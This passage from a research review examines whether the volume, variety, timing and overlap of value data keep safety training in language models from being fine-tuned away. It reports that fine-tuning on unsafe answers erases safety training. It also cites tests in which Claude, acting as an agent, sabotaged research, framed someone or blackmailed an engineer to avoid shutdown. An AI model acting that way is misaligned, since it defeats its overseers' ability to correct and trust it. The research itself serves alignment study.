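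This explanation removes part of the conflict. Suppose two models score 40 and 20 points above their pretrained level, and some amount of opposing training halves any such lead. The first model loses 20 points and the second loses 10. The first falls twice as fast but still scores 10 points higher, so a developer who cares about behaviour after fine-tuning should prefer it. However, losses proportional to the lead could never put the more aligned model behind. Ji and colleagues report that models with more positive training did end up with worse scores, so distance from the pretrained level cannot be the whole explanation.

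The datasets were also very small. If the reviews averaged 300 tokens, 10,000 of them would total 3 million tokens, and k for TinyLlama, which was trained on 3 trillion tokens, would be a million. With 1,000 reviews, k would be ten million. In the spring analogy, adding reviews in this range moves the model further from its pretrained state, but the alignment spring stays extremely weak. A value that takes up 1% of training may still resist fine-tuning well, because these experiments all used far smaller shares. They also fine-tuned on data that directly opposed the trained behaviour, so they are a poor guide to the effects of unrelated fine-tuning.

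Huang and colleagues, who found that longer alignment training did not slow its reversal, also tested whether reversal returned the models to their original state. They trained Gemma-2-2B on safe answers for between 128 and 1,024 steps, then on unsafe answers until its safety score matched the original model's. They then measured the average log-probability per token that the model assigned to the safe answers, where a number closer to zero means more probable. In one run, this was −1.376 before any safety training. After reversal, it was −1.152 for the model given 128 steps of safety training and −1.041 for the model given 1,024. Two other runs showed the same pattern.

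More training had therefore left a larger trace, even though the models' behaviour had returned to its starting point. A pull towards pretraining does not explain why the trace would grow with the amount of earlier training. The result only partly supports the view that volume protects, because the trace would be of little help to a user who receives an unsafe answer.

### When more pretraining makes a model fragile

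More pretraining sometimes makes a model's abilities easier to disturb, contrary to what we would expect if volume protected whatever a model learned from it. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, from different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always improved the model. But after fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations for training helpful and harmless assistants, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It also did worse on tests of reasoning and knowledge, falling to about the level of a copy pretrained on 1.5 trillion. The researchers did not see this reversal in 7-billion-parameter models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

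To find the cause, Springer and colleagues pretrained much smaller models on between 4 and 128 billion tokens and added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with more pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. A lower rate could reduce the damage, but sometimes the models then learned the new task less well.

The mathematical account uses a two-layer linear network, which learns the strongest patterns in its data first and weaker ones later. Later changes to the network can damage any pattern it has learned, so each new pattern makes it more vulnerable. The weaker patterns improve the model only slightly, and eventually the added vulnerability outweighs the improvement.

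Increased weight sensitivity could also explain the TinyLlama result. A model whose weights have become more sensitive would lose recent alignment faster under opposing training, even without a pull towards its pretraining behaviour. Ji and colleagues' experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Later work suggests that the number of tokens is only part of the problem. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that this makes models fragile by increasing their sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises as the weights move. They studied Apertus 8B and SmolLM3-3B, whose developers held the rate constant before lowering it. Estimated sharpness stayed flat during the constant phase and climbed steeply once the rate fell. In SmolLM3, forgetting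 after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives their explanation some support, since models did better after fine-tuning when the pretraining rate had never fallen.

Token count may still matter in its own right. In Springer and colleagues' small-model experiments, every pretraining run ended with a learning rate of zero, and models trained on more tokens were still more fragile. This evidence is not quite conclusive, because the longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates.

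Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, showed that developers can avoid much of the fragility. Their starting point is an approximation for the damage done by fine-tuning:

rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × (distance the weights move)² × curvature

Curvature here means how sharply the loss curves in the direction that fine-tuning moves the weights. One method for reducing it nudges the weights at each training step in the direction that raises the loss most, then computes the update from there. This favours weights that still have a low loss when changed slightly. In a 60-million-parameter model pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by 0.1 after pretraining with this method and by 0.5 after ordinary pretraining, for the same performance on code. The advantage grew with the amount of pretraining.

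The method also worked late in training. Watts and colleagues took a copy of OLMo-2-1B already trained on 4 trillion tokens and used the method to train it on 50 billion more. When they then fine-tuned it on mathematics, it forgot 31% less than a copy given an ordinary final stage of the same length.

These experiments measured general abilities, so the size of the effect on values is unknown. But they undermine any simple rule that more data means more protection, because two models trained on the same number of tokens can differ greatly in how much they forget, depending on how their developers trained them.

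### Share of training

Even without the theorem, a defender of volume can argue that a value's share of all training matters more than its absolute number of tokens. A hundred billion value tokens are 1% of a 10-trillion-token pretraining run but only 0.1% of a 100-trillion-token one. On this view, expanding pretraining without adding value data makes the value less durable. The TinyLlama result is consistent with this, but greater sensitivity would explain it equally well.

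If the share of training data matters, experiments with a few thousand examples might also be misleading. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on data that was roughly 1% documents about well-behaved AI systems. The advantage this gave it over a model trained without those documents shrank during assistant training but did not disappear.

Three models would be enough for a first test of whether a value's durability depends on the share of value data in pretraining or on its absolute amount. One would have 1 billion value tokens in 100 billion tokens of pretraining, another would have 1 billion in 1 trillion, and the last would have 10 billion in 1 trillion. If durability depends on the share, the two models with a 1% share should keep the value equally well after identical fine-tuning. If it depends on the absolute amount, the two models with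 1 billion value tokens should match, and the model with 10 billion should do better. The experimenters would also have to check that the models were equally sensitive to changes in their weights before fine-tuning. Otherwise, a value could look less durable after longer pretraining only because the whole model had become easier to disturb.

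## The view that spread protects

Few developers can write enough value data to rival the volume of pretraining data, but they can make it more varied. Huang and colleagues give the most detailed argument that variety makes values harder to fine-tune away. Their theory predicts that a model that expresses a value in only a few ways should lose it faster under further training. They tested this on models that had learned to refuse harmful requests, some in one fixed sentence and others in a wide range of styles.

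### Driving force and rebound force

The theory tracks an alignment score, S, which is the probability that the model gives an aligned answer to a random prompt. "Aligned" can mean any property a judge can check, such as safety or a positive tone. If a judge finds 900 of 1,000 answers to harmful requests safe, S is about 0.9.

Huang and colleagues split the change in S at each step of supervised fine-tuning into two terms. The driving force comes from the new data, and is positive if the data look more like the model's aligned answers than its unaligned ones. The rebound force comes from the model's own answers. Each training step pushes up the answers in the data and pushes down every answer in proportion to its current probability. It therefore pushes down an answer the model gives 90% of the time much harder than any one of ten answers it gives 9% of the time each. The word "rebound" comes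 from Ji and colleagues' work on elasticity, but here the force depends on the model's current answers rather than the size of the pretraining data.

The simplest case treats an answer as a single token, its opening, and assumes that training on one opening has no direct effect on the others. The change in S is then approximately

η S(1 − S) × (driving force + rebound force)

where η is the learning rate and

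driving force = Σᵢ (aᵢ − uᵢ) pᵢ

rebound force = −S Σᵢ aᵢ² + (1 − S) Σᵢ uᵢ²

Here aᵢ is the share of the model's aligned answers that begin with opening i, uᵢ is the corresponding share for its unaligned answers, and pᵢ is the opening's share of the new data. The sums of squares measure how concentrated the answers are on a few openings. They equal 1 if all the answers begin the same way and 0.1 if the answers are split evenly among ten openings.

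Suppose 90% of a model's answers are aligned, and the unaligned ones are spread evenly over ten openings. If every aligned answer begins the same way, the rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If the aligned answers are also spread evenly over ten openings, it is −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08. If the new data exert no driving force, the model with one aligned opening would lose alignment about eleven times as fast as the model with ten. If the new data consist of the unaligned answers, the driving force is −0.1 for both models, and the model with one aligned opening would lose alignment five and a half times as fast. In this example, variety makes a bigger relative difference when the later training is unrelated to the value.

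In a real model, training on one opening also changes the probability of similar ones. These effects, which the full theory represents with a matrix called a kernel, can cancel most of the benefit of variety. Suppose the ten aligned openings are close paraphrases, and training on any one shifts each of the others 90% as much. The rebound force is then −0.81, barely weaker than with a single fixed opening. A developer who rewords an apology ten times may therefore gain almost nothing from the added variety.

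### Four sets of safe answers

Huang and colleagues tested the prediction by pairing the harmful requests that Qi and colleagues had collected with four sets of safe answers. In the narrowest set, every answer was "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." The second set used ten such sentences, chosen at random. The third contained full answers written by Qwen3-8B. The fourth and most varied set contained the same model's rewrites of those answers in ten styles, including witty, poetic and technical.

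The team trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on each set, repeating every run with three random seeds. They started from base models, which had no earlier safety training, and first fine-tuned them on a cleaned version of Alpaca to teach them to follow instructions. After the safety training, they fine-tuned the models again on either unsafe answers to the harmful requests or the cleaned Alpaca data.

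In both cases, models with narrower safety training lost it faster than models with more varied training. The comparison is between models at the same safety rate, so different starting rates alone do not explain the result. Models with more varied training also had higher safety rates to begin with.

The Alpaca result matters more to most developers, but it may overstate the danger of unrelated data. These models had trained on Alpaca just before the safety stage, so training on it again partly returned them to an earlier state. A model that has learned to give one fixed apology in the safety stage may also start apologising to people who ask for recipes. Alpaca's helpful answers would then contradict what the model had learned, so the later training would not be unrelated to the safety training.

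The four datasets also differed in more than variety. The fixed apology is about ten tokens long, while a full answer can run to several paragraphs and explain why the request is harmful. Comparing the full answers with their restyled versions comes closer to testing variety alone.

Huang and colleagues see the lower safety rates after narrow training as further evidence of rebound. The simple case does not support this, because concentration also strengthens the driving force. If the two models in the worked example trained on more of their own aligned answers, the forces would total 0.11 for the model with one opening and 0.02 for the model with ten. The narrower model would improve faster, so something else probably explains the lower safety rates after narrow training.

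The team describe their experiments as consistent with the theory, but they did not measure the two forces, which would be impractical to compute for a large language model. They also assume that the pattern of influence between tokens stays roughly stable during training. That is plausible for a short round of supervised fine-tuning on models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, but they do not know whether it holds at industrial scale. They have not extended the full theory to preference training or reinforcement learning.

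### A longer first stage

The same team also varied how long the first stage lasted. They trained models on safe answers to 8,192 requests from BeaverTails, for up to 1,024 steps, and then on unsafe answers. Safety quickly fell back to its starting level however long the first stage had lasted. An experiment with film reviews gave the same result. So did a reversed experiment, in which models first learned to give harmful advice and then stopped after a few steps of training on good advice.

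This counts against the idea that more training on a value is enough to protect it from conflicting data. It is weaker evidence about whether more distinct examples would protect it, because the longest runs probably doubled the training by repeating examples the model had already seen. With four examples on each of four processors, 512 steps would cover the 8,192 examples once.

Models with a longer first stage relearned the trained behaviour faster. Huang and colleagues tested this in a third stage, where they trained the models again on the kind of data used in the first. To make the comparison fair, they started each model from the point in the second stage at which its score had returned to its level before any value training. For safety and film reviews, the scores matched that level to within half a percentage point.

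The formula for the driving force suggests one possible explanation for savings, or faster relearning. A model can return to its old share of safe answers without returning to its old mix of them. Suppose the answers in the training data all begin with one particular apology. Before any safety training, a tenth of the model's safe answers might begin with that apology, which gives a driving force of 0.1. If nine tenths of them do after the reversal, the driving force is 0.9, although the safety score is the same.

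The first stage's trace in the models' log-probabilities grew much more slowly than the number of training steps. In one run, increasing the steps from 128 to 1,024 enlarged the trace by about half for the safety data and by only about 18% for positive film reviews.

Models that had learned to give harmful advice and then unlearned it also picked it up again quickly, so a developer who has trained a fault out of a model cannot assume it is gone for good.

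### Varied wording and varied situations

Huang and colleagues varied the wording and style of the safe answers, but all four sets responded to the same requests. This is like teaching the shop's chatbot in the earlier example ten ways to tell the customer about the faulty kettle. The study does not show whether training on dilemmas about tax returns and failed experiments would make honesty last longer.

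The theory gives some reason to expect that training on honest answers about varied subjects would make honesty harder to fine-tune away. Honest answers about kettles and about tax returns share fewer words than two versions of an apology, so training that makes one kind of answer less likely should have less effect on the other. The same reasoning suggests that developers gain less from rewording honest answers than from rewording refusals. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes refusals as unusually uniform in vocabulary and barely dependent on the request, beyond a rough signal that it is harmful. It raises the possibility that such behaviour is easy to learn and easy to overwrite. Honest answers already vary more than refusals because they have to mention specifics, such as the crack in the kettle or the missing receipt.

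Format may matter as well, since fairly repetitive documents about animal welfare have outlasted more varied conversations.

Variety can also mean training several different values at once, and there is some evidence that this has a downside. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained 64 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on a random set of six values from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how its Claude models should behave. They measured how similar the values in each set were, using the difference in the model's internal activity between responses that support a value and responses that oppose it. They then added a message to the conversation that went against the trained values and checked whether the model still kept to them.

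Models trained on more similar values held up better (rank correlation 0.43). Similarity between written descriptions of the values did not predict this (correlation 0.12). Liu and colleagues pressured the models in conversation, not through further training, so the result is only weak evidence about durability under fine-tuning. It also concerns variety across values, and training one value across many situations might have quite different effects. Still, developers who add loosely related virtues to a dataset should not assume that the virtues will support each other.

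### Anthropic's evidence on variety

Some of the most striking results supporting broad value data come from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it acts as an autonomous agent. Depending on the dilemma, it can sabotage research, frame someone for a crime, or blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

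Averaged over these tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, of very similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. The team then had the model write new responses under extra instructions, such as to think carefully about its role and avoid deception, and removed the instructions before training. The new responses contained more ethical reasoning, and training on the best version of this dataset lowered the rate to about 3%. Increasing that dataset to about 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%.

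A much smaller dataset matched this result with 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. The assistant has no tools and no decision of its own to make, so the conversations are quite unlike the tests. The model trained on them also did better on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour than models trained on near-copies of the tests.

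This is good evidence that the number of tokens is a poor guide to the effect of value data, but it is less clear that variety made the difference. In the last step of producing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution more closely. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, close to the rate with no extra training. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only to 2%. The dilemmas were just as varied without the final rewrite, so most of the benefit depended on the quality of the responses.

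A second experiment isolates the effect of variety better. The team ran reinforcement learning on chats in which a user makes a harmful request, and added tool descriptions and longer, more varied background instructions to some of them. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful. Performance on the agent dilemmas improved faster with the altered chats, by a small but significant amount. Variety might not be the whole explanation, though, because the dilemmas also involve tools and the additions made the training look a little more like the test.

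Both experiments measure how far good behaviour generalises beyond the situations in training, not whether it survives later fine-tuning. A model might behave well in many new situations and still lose that tendency after fine-tuning on coding exercises. Generalisation could even make a value less durable, because the shared representations that let it generalise also expose it to interference.

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether some of their improvements lasted. They trained a smaller Claude model on documents about the constitution, and it kept its advantage through subsequent reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning environments targeted harmlessness, so the later training supported the value. A more demanding test would start with the models trained on 3 million tokens of advice and on 85 million tokens of near-copies. Both misbehave about 1% of the time, so if the team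 fine-tuned them on the same code, any later difference between them would come from the earlier data.

### Overlap with later training

Other research suggests that the similarity between value data and later data matters more than how varied the value data are. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) controlled the safety data by fine-tuning base models themselves, using 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with safe answers to harmful requests from BeaverTails. For each later task, they ranked the 7,774 safety examples by how similar the model's internal representations of them were to its representations of the task data. They then trained separate models on 1,000 or 5,000 of these examples, choosing the most similar, the least similar, or a random selection.

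The harmless later tasks were Alpaca and SAMSum, a set of 16,000 chat conversations with summaries. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B answered unsafely.

| Safety data | Before later training | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 55.3 | 55.7 |
| 1,000 most similar | 21.7 | 48.3 | 55.0 |
| 1,000 random | 21.7 | 56.3 | 48.7 |
| 1,000 least similar | 21.3 | 45.3 | 47.7 |
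| 5,000 most similar | 7.0 | 44.7 | 39.0 |
| 5,000 random | 6.7 | 41.3 | 36.7 |
| 5,000 least similar | 6.7 | 39.7 | 35.7 |
| All 7,774 | 3.3 | 32.3 | 29.7 |

The models trained on the least similar examples stayed safer than those trained on the most similar ones. With only about 300 test requests, a gap of five points could easily be chance. But Hsiung and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-2-13B and two Gemma-2 models, and the least similar examples produced the safer model in all 16 comparisons on harmless tasks, by about 1 to 20 points.

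Some of these gaps existed before the later training began. After fine-tuning on SAMSum, Llama-2-13B gave unsafe answers 80.3% of the time if it had first been trained on the 5,000 most similar examples, and 70.0% of the time if it had been trained on the 5,000 least similar. But the models trained on similar examples had started about 6 points worse on average, so the later training accounts for roughly 4 of the 10 points.

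The result fits the account of interference in linear models, where later data do the most damage if they use the same weights as the value but require different answers. It is also indirect evidence against a simple version of the view that spread protects. A random selection probably covers a wider range of requests than either extreme, yet it did worse than the least similar examples in all 16 comparisons and, with Alpaca, often did worse than the most similar ones too. The evidence is indirect because Hsiung and colleagues did not measure the variety within each selection.

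They also found that narrow *later* data can be especially damaging. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 Alpaca questions that ask for lists, such as "Give three tips for staying healthy." This harmed the model's safety 15.7% more than fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples selected with other researchers' method for their similarity to harmful data. A durability test that uses only a broad mixture of later data could therefore miss the effect of a customer's repetitive dataset.

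*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) extends the argument about overlap from refusals to a value, concern for animals. A model acquired this concern in midtraining, and later training for helpfulness weakened it, while training on code preserved it. The result held for two datasets and two training methods. Requests for everyday help presumably overlap more with situations that affect animals than code does, since people ask assistants about cooking, pets and pests.

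A developer could try to apply these findings by choosing value data that differ from the data used in later fine-tuning. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a company offering fine-tuning could keep several safety-trained models and give each customer the one whose safety data least resemble the customer's dataset. But a developer who releases a single model cannot know what every customer will train it on, and value data that differ from one customer's dataset may resemble another's.

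Discarding the overlapping examples would probably be a mistake, even when the task is known. The full set of 7,774 safety examples included all of the most similar ones, yet it left models safer than the 5,000 least similar examples did in seven of eight comparisons on harmless tasks. In the eighth, it was less than a point behind. The additional examples increased both volume and coverage, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed, but together they outweighed any harm from overlap.

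## The view that timing matters more than amount

A developer can also change when a model sees the value data, without writing more of it. If values behave like the abilities that Feng and colleagues studied, moving some of the data into pretraining could make a value last longer under later fine-tuning.

### Same score, different forgetting

Feng and colleagues trained each model in three stages. They pretrained it on C4, a large collection of web text, then post-trained it on a smaller dataset to teach it an ability, and finally fine-tuned it on 200 million tokens of different data. The post-training dataset was either MusicPile, for music, or FLAN, for following instructions. The fine-tuning data was either chemistry text or whichever of MusicPile and FLAN the model had not been post-trained on. Most of the models had 135 million parameters and were pretrained on about 10 billion tokens.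 The team repeated the main comparisons with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. They measured each ability by the model's loss on held-out text.

The first experiment varied λ, the fraction of the music dataset that the model also saw during pretraining, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. It used datasets of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens, the largest of which made up only about 3% of pretraining. Every model then trained on the full music dataset until it stopped improving, and at that point the music loss was nearly the same for every λ. After fine-tuning on chemistry, the models with a higher λ had a lower music loss at all three dataset sizes, a difference that comparing their music loss before fine-tuning would not have revealed.

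In that experiment, the models with early exposure were also trained on more music in total. The second experiment removed this difference by training each model on every music token exactly once, and λ set how many of those tokens came in pretraining. Moving more of them into pretraining made the model worse at music right after post-training but better at it after the chemistry stage. The amount of music data cannot explain this result, so it is the best evidence that timing itself matters.

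However, moving the music data from post-training to pretraining also spread it out among web pages instead of keeping it in one block. The benefit could come from this dilution rather than the earlier timing, in which case a diluted mixture near the end of pretraining might work just as well.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the best split of the data lies between the two extremes. That makes sense for a developer who wants good performance both before and after fine-tuning. The best split for retention alone is less clear, because they also report that retention improved consistently as λ rose, which would favour putting all the data in pretraining.

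The team then tried many combinations of training settings. At 135 million parameters, early exposure gave a better trade-off between keeping the old ability and learning the new one in all four sequences of datasets. At 1 billion parameters, it still did so for music but made no noticeable difference to how well the model retained FLAN. This makes it harder to apply the result to values, because following instructions is closer than music to a general way of behaving. Early exposure did help at this size with Tulu 3, a newer instruction dataset that includes some safety examples, but the loss was measured over the whole dataset, so it doesn't show whether the model retained the safety part.

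### Why early data might last

Feng and colleagues explain their results with a two-layer linear network like the one Springer and colleagues used. A feature in this network is a direction in the input, and its strength is how much the output depends on that direction.

In an example with two features, general text, music and chemistry all use the first. Its correct strength is 0.1 for general text and chemistry but 0.5 for music. Only music uses the second, with a correct strength of 5.

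The network learns strong features before weak ones, and during pretraining the strength that counts is an average over all the data. For the music-only feature, this is the fraction of music in the data multiplied by 5:

| Music in pretraining | Music-only feature | Shared feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.100 |
| 1% | 0.05 | 0.104 |
| 3% | 0.15 | 0.112 |

With 3% music, the network learns the music-only feature first. The order switches at about 2.2% music, but would switch at about 1% if the feature had a strength of 10. A small amount of early data can therefore be enough for the network to learn a strong feature first.

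Suppose pretraining ends when the network has learned only one of the two features. Without music in pretraining, the shared feature is at 0.1 and the music-only feature is at 0. Post-training on music cannot add the missing feature. A feature's strength is the product of a weight in each layer, and the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so if both are zero, neither changes. Post-training can therefore reduce the music loss only by raising the shared feature from 0.1 to 0.5. Training on chemistry then returns it to 0.1, erasing everything the network gained in post-training.

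With 3% music in pretraining, the network already has the music-only feature, and post-training raises it to 5. Chemistry text never activates this feature, so the feature's gradient is zero during the last stage and it stays at 5.

The contrast is weaker in a real network. Its weights start small rather than at zero, so enough late training could probably build the missing feature. And a network with time to learn both features in pretraining would use both for music, and training on chemistry would then overwrite only the shared part.

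The published proof also relies on two conditions that no mixing fraction can satisfy together. The first is that the music-only feature outranks the shared one in the mixed data, which is possible only if it is stronger than the shared feature in music. The second is that its strength is less than half the difference between the shared feature's strength in music and in general text, which makes it weaker than the shared feature in music. The second condition seems unnecessary, and the example above doesn't use it, so the proof can probably be repaired. Until it is, the case for early exposure depends on the experiments.

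If the explanation is right, timing and amount are linked, because the threshold depends on the data's share of pretraining. The 300 million music tokens were about 3% of pretraining for the smaller models, but would be about 0.005% for Olmo 3. A feature in that data would have to be about 600 times as strong to have the same average strength across Olmo 3's pretraining. To reach 3% of Olmo 3's pretraining, a developer would need almost 180 billion tokens of value data.

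### Rehearsal and dropout in post-training

Many developers start from a model that someone else pretrained, so they cannot use early exposure. Feng and colleagues also tested two changes to post-training. In the first, a form of rehearsal, they mixed general web text into the music or instruction data. The second was dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step so that an ability cannot depend on just a few units.

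In the 135-million-parameter models, rehearsal with 1% general text or a small amount of dropout improved retention of the new ability, with or without early exposure. At 1 billion parameters, dropout still improved retention of music, although many of those runs lost more of their general ability. Rehearsal with 1% or 10% general text did little for music but still protected general ability. Combining early exposure with both methods gave the best retention of music.

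The weak effect of rehearsal is also some evidence that dilution doesn't fully explain the effect of early exposure. But a post-training mixture with 10% general text is still far less diluted than pretraining, where at least 97% of the text was general.

### How early the data should come

In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) tested early exposure with much longer pretraining. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens, of which up to 5% came from a 300-million-token dataset of music, mathematical proofs or chemistry. They then fine-tuned each model on the same dataset. The models with early exposure had 2.0% lower loss on music, 1.5% on proofs and 0.8% on chemistry than models that first saw the data in fine-tuning. These percentages understate the benefit, because models without early exposure to the music data needed 1.75 times as much pretraining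 to reach the same music loss, and on proofs the 1-billion-parameter model with early exposure beat a 3-billion-parameter model without it.

Early exposure helped most with the kinds of text that ordinary pretraining covers worst. In a separate experiment on English-to-Japanese translation, the gain from early exposure rose from about 2% to 5% as the team cut the share of Japanese text in the rest of pretraining from 10% to 0.1%. If values follow the same pattern, early exposure should do more for an invented code of conduct than for honesty, which the web already discusses at length.

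Baek and colleagues' results show how well a model learns something but not how long the model retains it, because they did not add a later stage of unrelated training. They attribute much of the gain to dilution, in which the surrounding general text keeps a model from memorising a small dataset. A model that had already seen the music data 33 times in pretraining overfitted less during fine-tuning than one seeing it for the first time.

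With smaller datasets, starting early could give worse results than starting late. If music makes up 0.1% of 200 billion training tokens, a model trains on 200 million tokens of music, or nearly seven passes over a 30-million-token dataset. Packing the same 200 million tokens into the last tenth of pretraining gave better results than any mixture that ran from the start. With a dataset of only 3 million tokens, the model overfitted badly even with the late start. Value datasets are often this small. The ethical advice dataset that worked well for Kutasov and colleagues was 3 million tokens, so a developer who wanted to use such data from the start of pretraining would probably have to write much more of it.

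Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, studied safety, which is closer to values. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and introduced safety data at the start, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or never. The safety data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the risks, and conversations in which an assistant declines harmful requests. Until the safety data was added, the models trained only on text that had passed a safety filter. All the models then received the same instruction and safety training, followed by one pass through GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

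The models differed most clearly after the mathematics training. With ordinary sampling, the safest model was the one given value data from 20% of the way through training. Starting from the beginning was safest only with a decoding method that discards continuations the model predicts to be harmful.

Models that started receiving safety data earlier also received more of it, so the experiment does not hold volume fixed. But the model with the earliest start and the most safety data was not the safest under ordinary sampling, which is evidence against both volume as the whole explanation and a rule that earlier is always better. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need some general knowledge before it can learn more than shallow rules about safety. Every model that received safety data kept receiving it until the end of pretraining, so the study compares longer with shorter exposure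 and cannot show what early data would do alone. Tice and colleagues found that inserting their documents about well-behaved AI systems only late in training produced most of the benefit.

### Timing tested on values

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) ran the closest equivalent of the fixed-budget music experiment for values in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They wrote a constitution for an AI assistant and had a language model add first-person reflections based on it to about 10% of their pretraining documents. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.5% of the 500 billion pretraining tokens. They trained one 3-billion-parameter model on the reflections throughout pretraining and another on the same reflections only in the last tenth. Both models then had the same post-training.

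The team tested the models on moral dilemmas unlike anything in the reflections. In one, an AI finds fabricated results in a drug trial and must report them or hide them so that patients can keep getting the drug. The model with early reflections preferred the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the model with late ones. The gap was only about 4 points between smaller models trained on 100 billion tokens, so small experiments may understate the importance of timing. Timing seems to have mattered for the model's values but not for its refusals, since the late reflections worked as well as the early ones or slightly better on prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

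Minder and colleagues then trained the models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All the models got worse at following the constitution and at the dilemmas, but those with early reflections stayed ahead. Early reflections did not clearly protect refusals. On one set of harmful requests, the rate of harmful answers rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model.

The models given early exposure to value data were already ahead before the later training, so their staying ahead does not show that they forgot less. Feng and colleagues' models performed equally well before the last stage, so the difference afterwards had to come from how much each one forgot. For values, the evidence so far shows that early exposure can give a model a lead that survives some unrelated training. That may be enough for a developer, but it does not establish that early exposure makes the value itself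 more durable.

The lead on the dilemmas also depended on post-training. Most of it disappeared when the team replaced answers that expressed the same outlook as the reflections with ordinary answers to the same prompts. Early exposure may therefore help a model learn a value without removing the need for good value data later.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) compares models that learned to reflect on safety only in post-training with models that learned it in both pretraining and post-training. Both kinds held up under harmless fine-tuning, and the early training made a clear difference only under hostile fine-tuning. The models trained early also received more of this training in total, so the amount could explain that difference.

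None of these studies tested whether early exposure protects a value during later reinforcement learning. Feng et al. and Minder et al. both name this as an open question. This is a large gap because leading developers now use reinforcement learning on a very large scale.

### Whether a value can have features of its own

In the linear network, what was learned about music survives training on chemistry because chemistry text never activates the music-only feature. But honesty is supposed to apply to chemistry too. If the features behind honesty were active in every task, any later training could change them, and early exposure could not protect them in the way the theory describes.

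But a value that applies in every context may not be active in all of them. Most coding exercises offer no opportunity to deceive anyone, so fine-tuning on thousands of them might not change a feature that responds only when the truth would disappoint someone. Fine-tuning on sales transcripts, where such situations are common, would be much more likely to change it.

Separation also limits how far a value generalises. If the features that encode a value are never active while a model writes code, they cannot make it report that its code failed a test. Baines and colleagues' model still endorsed the charter in conversation after it had largely stopped acting on it, possibly because the value survived mainly in features that are active in conversation.

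Mixing data does not always produce separate features. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the examples they had just seen. Some models received an equal mixture of the two tasks throughout, while others began with 90% of their examples from one task and moved gradually to an equal mixture. Among the evenly trained models that learned both tasks, disabling one attention block cut accuracy to 52% on one task and 43% on the other, so both tasks relied on the same part of the network. In the models that began with mostly one task, disabling that block cut accuracy on one task to 2% and left the other at 99%.

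The difference mattered in later training. When the team taught the models to refuse one task, the evenly trained models wrongly refused the other far more often. So the schedule can determine whether two things end up in separate parts of a network, and an even mixture from the start may be the wrong schedule. This does not contradict the music experiments, in which a small share of music in pretraining came before a stage of only music.

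A value that applies everywhere could also last because it already fits the later training data. In the linear network, another group of features needs the same strength for every task. Later training leaves these features unchanged because their strengths are already correct for the new data. Honesty might last in the same way if the code, chemistry and customer-service transcripts in later training were all consistent with it. Its durability would then depend on the later data, and early exposure would matter less.

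To tell these explanations apart, a developer could teach honesty to one model early and to another late, using the same data and making sure both score the same on honesty afterwards. The developer could then fine-tune separate copies of each model on code, customer-service transcripts and sales transcripts. If separate features protect honesty, the early model's advantage should be largest after code and smallest after sales, where questions of honesty come up most often.

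The evidence from larger models fits both explanations. Feng and colleagues took OLMo 2, a public 7-billion-parameter model, after its supervised fine-tuning and trained it further on 52 million tokens of chemistry. They then measured how much it forgot of 50,000 examples from the supervised stage. Among examples the model had predicted equally well before the chemistry training, it forgot those already familiar after pretraining about a quarter as much as the others. The familiar examples might have had their own features since pretraining, or they might have relied on features that chemistry text uses in the same way.

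## The view that later training decides

The fourth view is that a developer's earlier choices about the volume, spread and timing of value training matter little once the later data favour something else, because a few direct examples of behaviour can outweigh millions of tokens of text about values. The best evidence is the shipping experiment by Baines and colleagues, in which changing 2% of the final examples cut how often a model followed its charter from 90% to 13%.

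### The dispatch office

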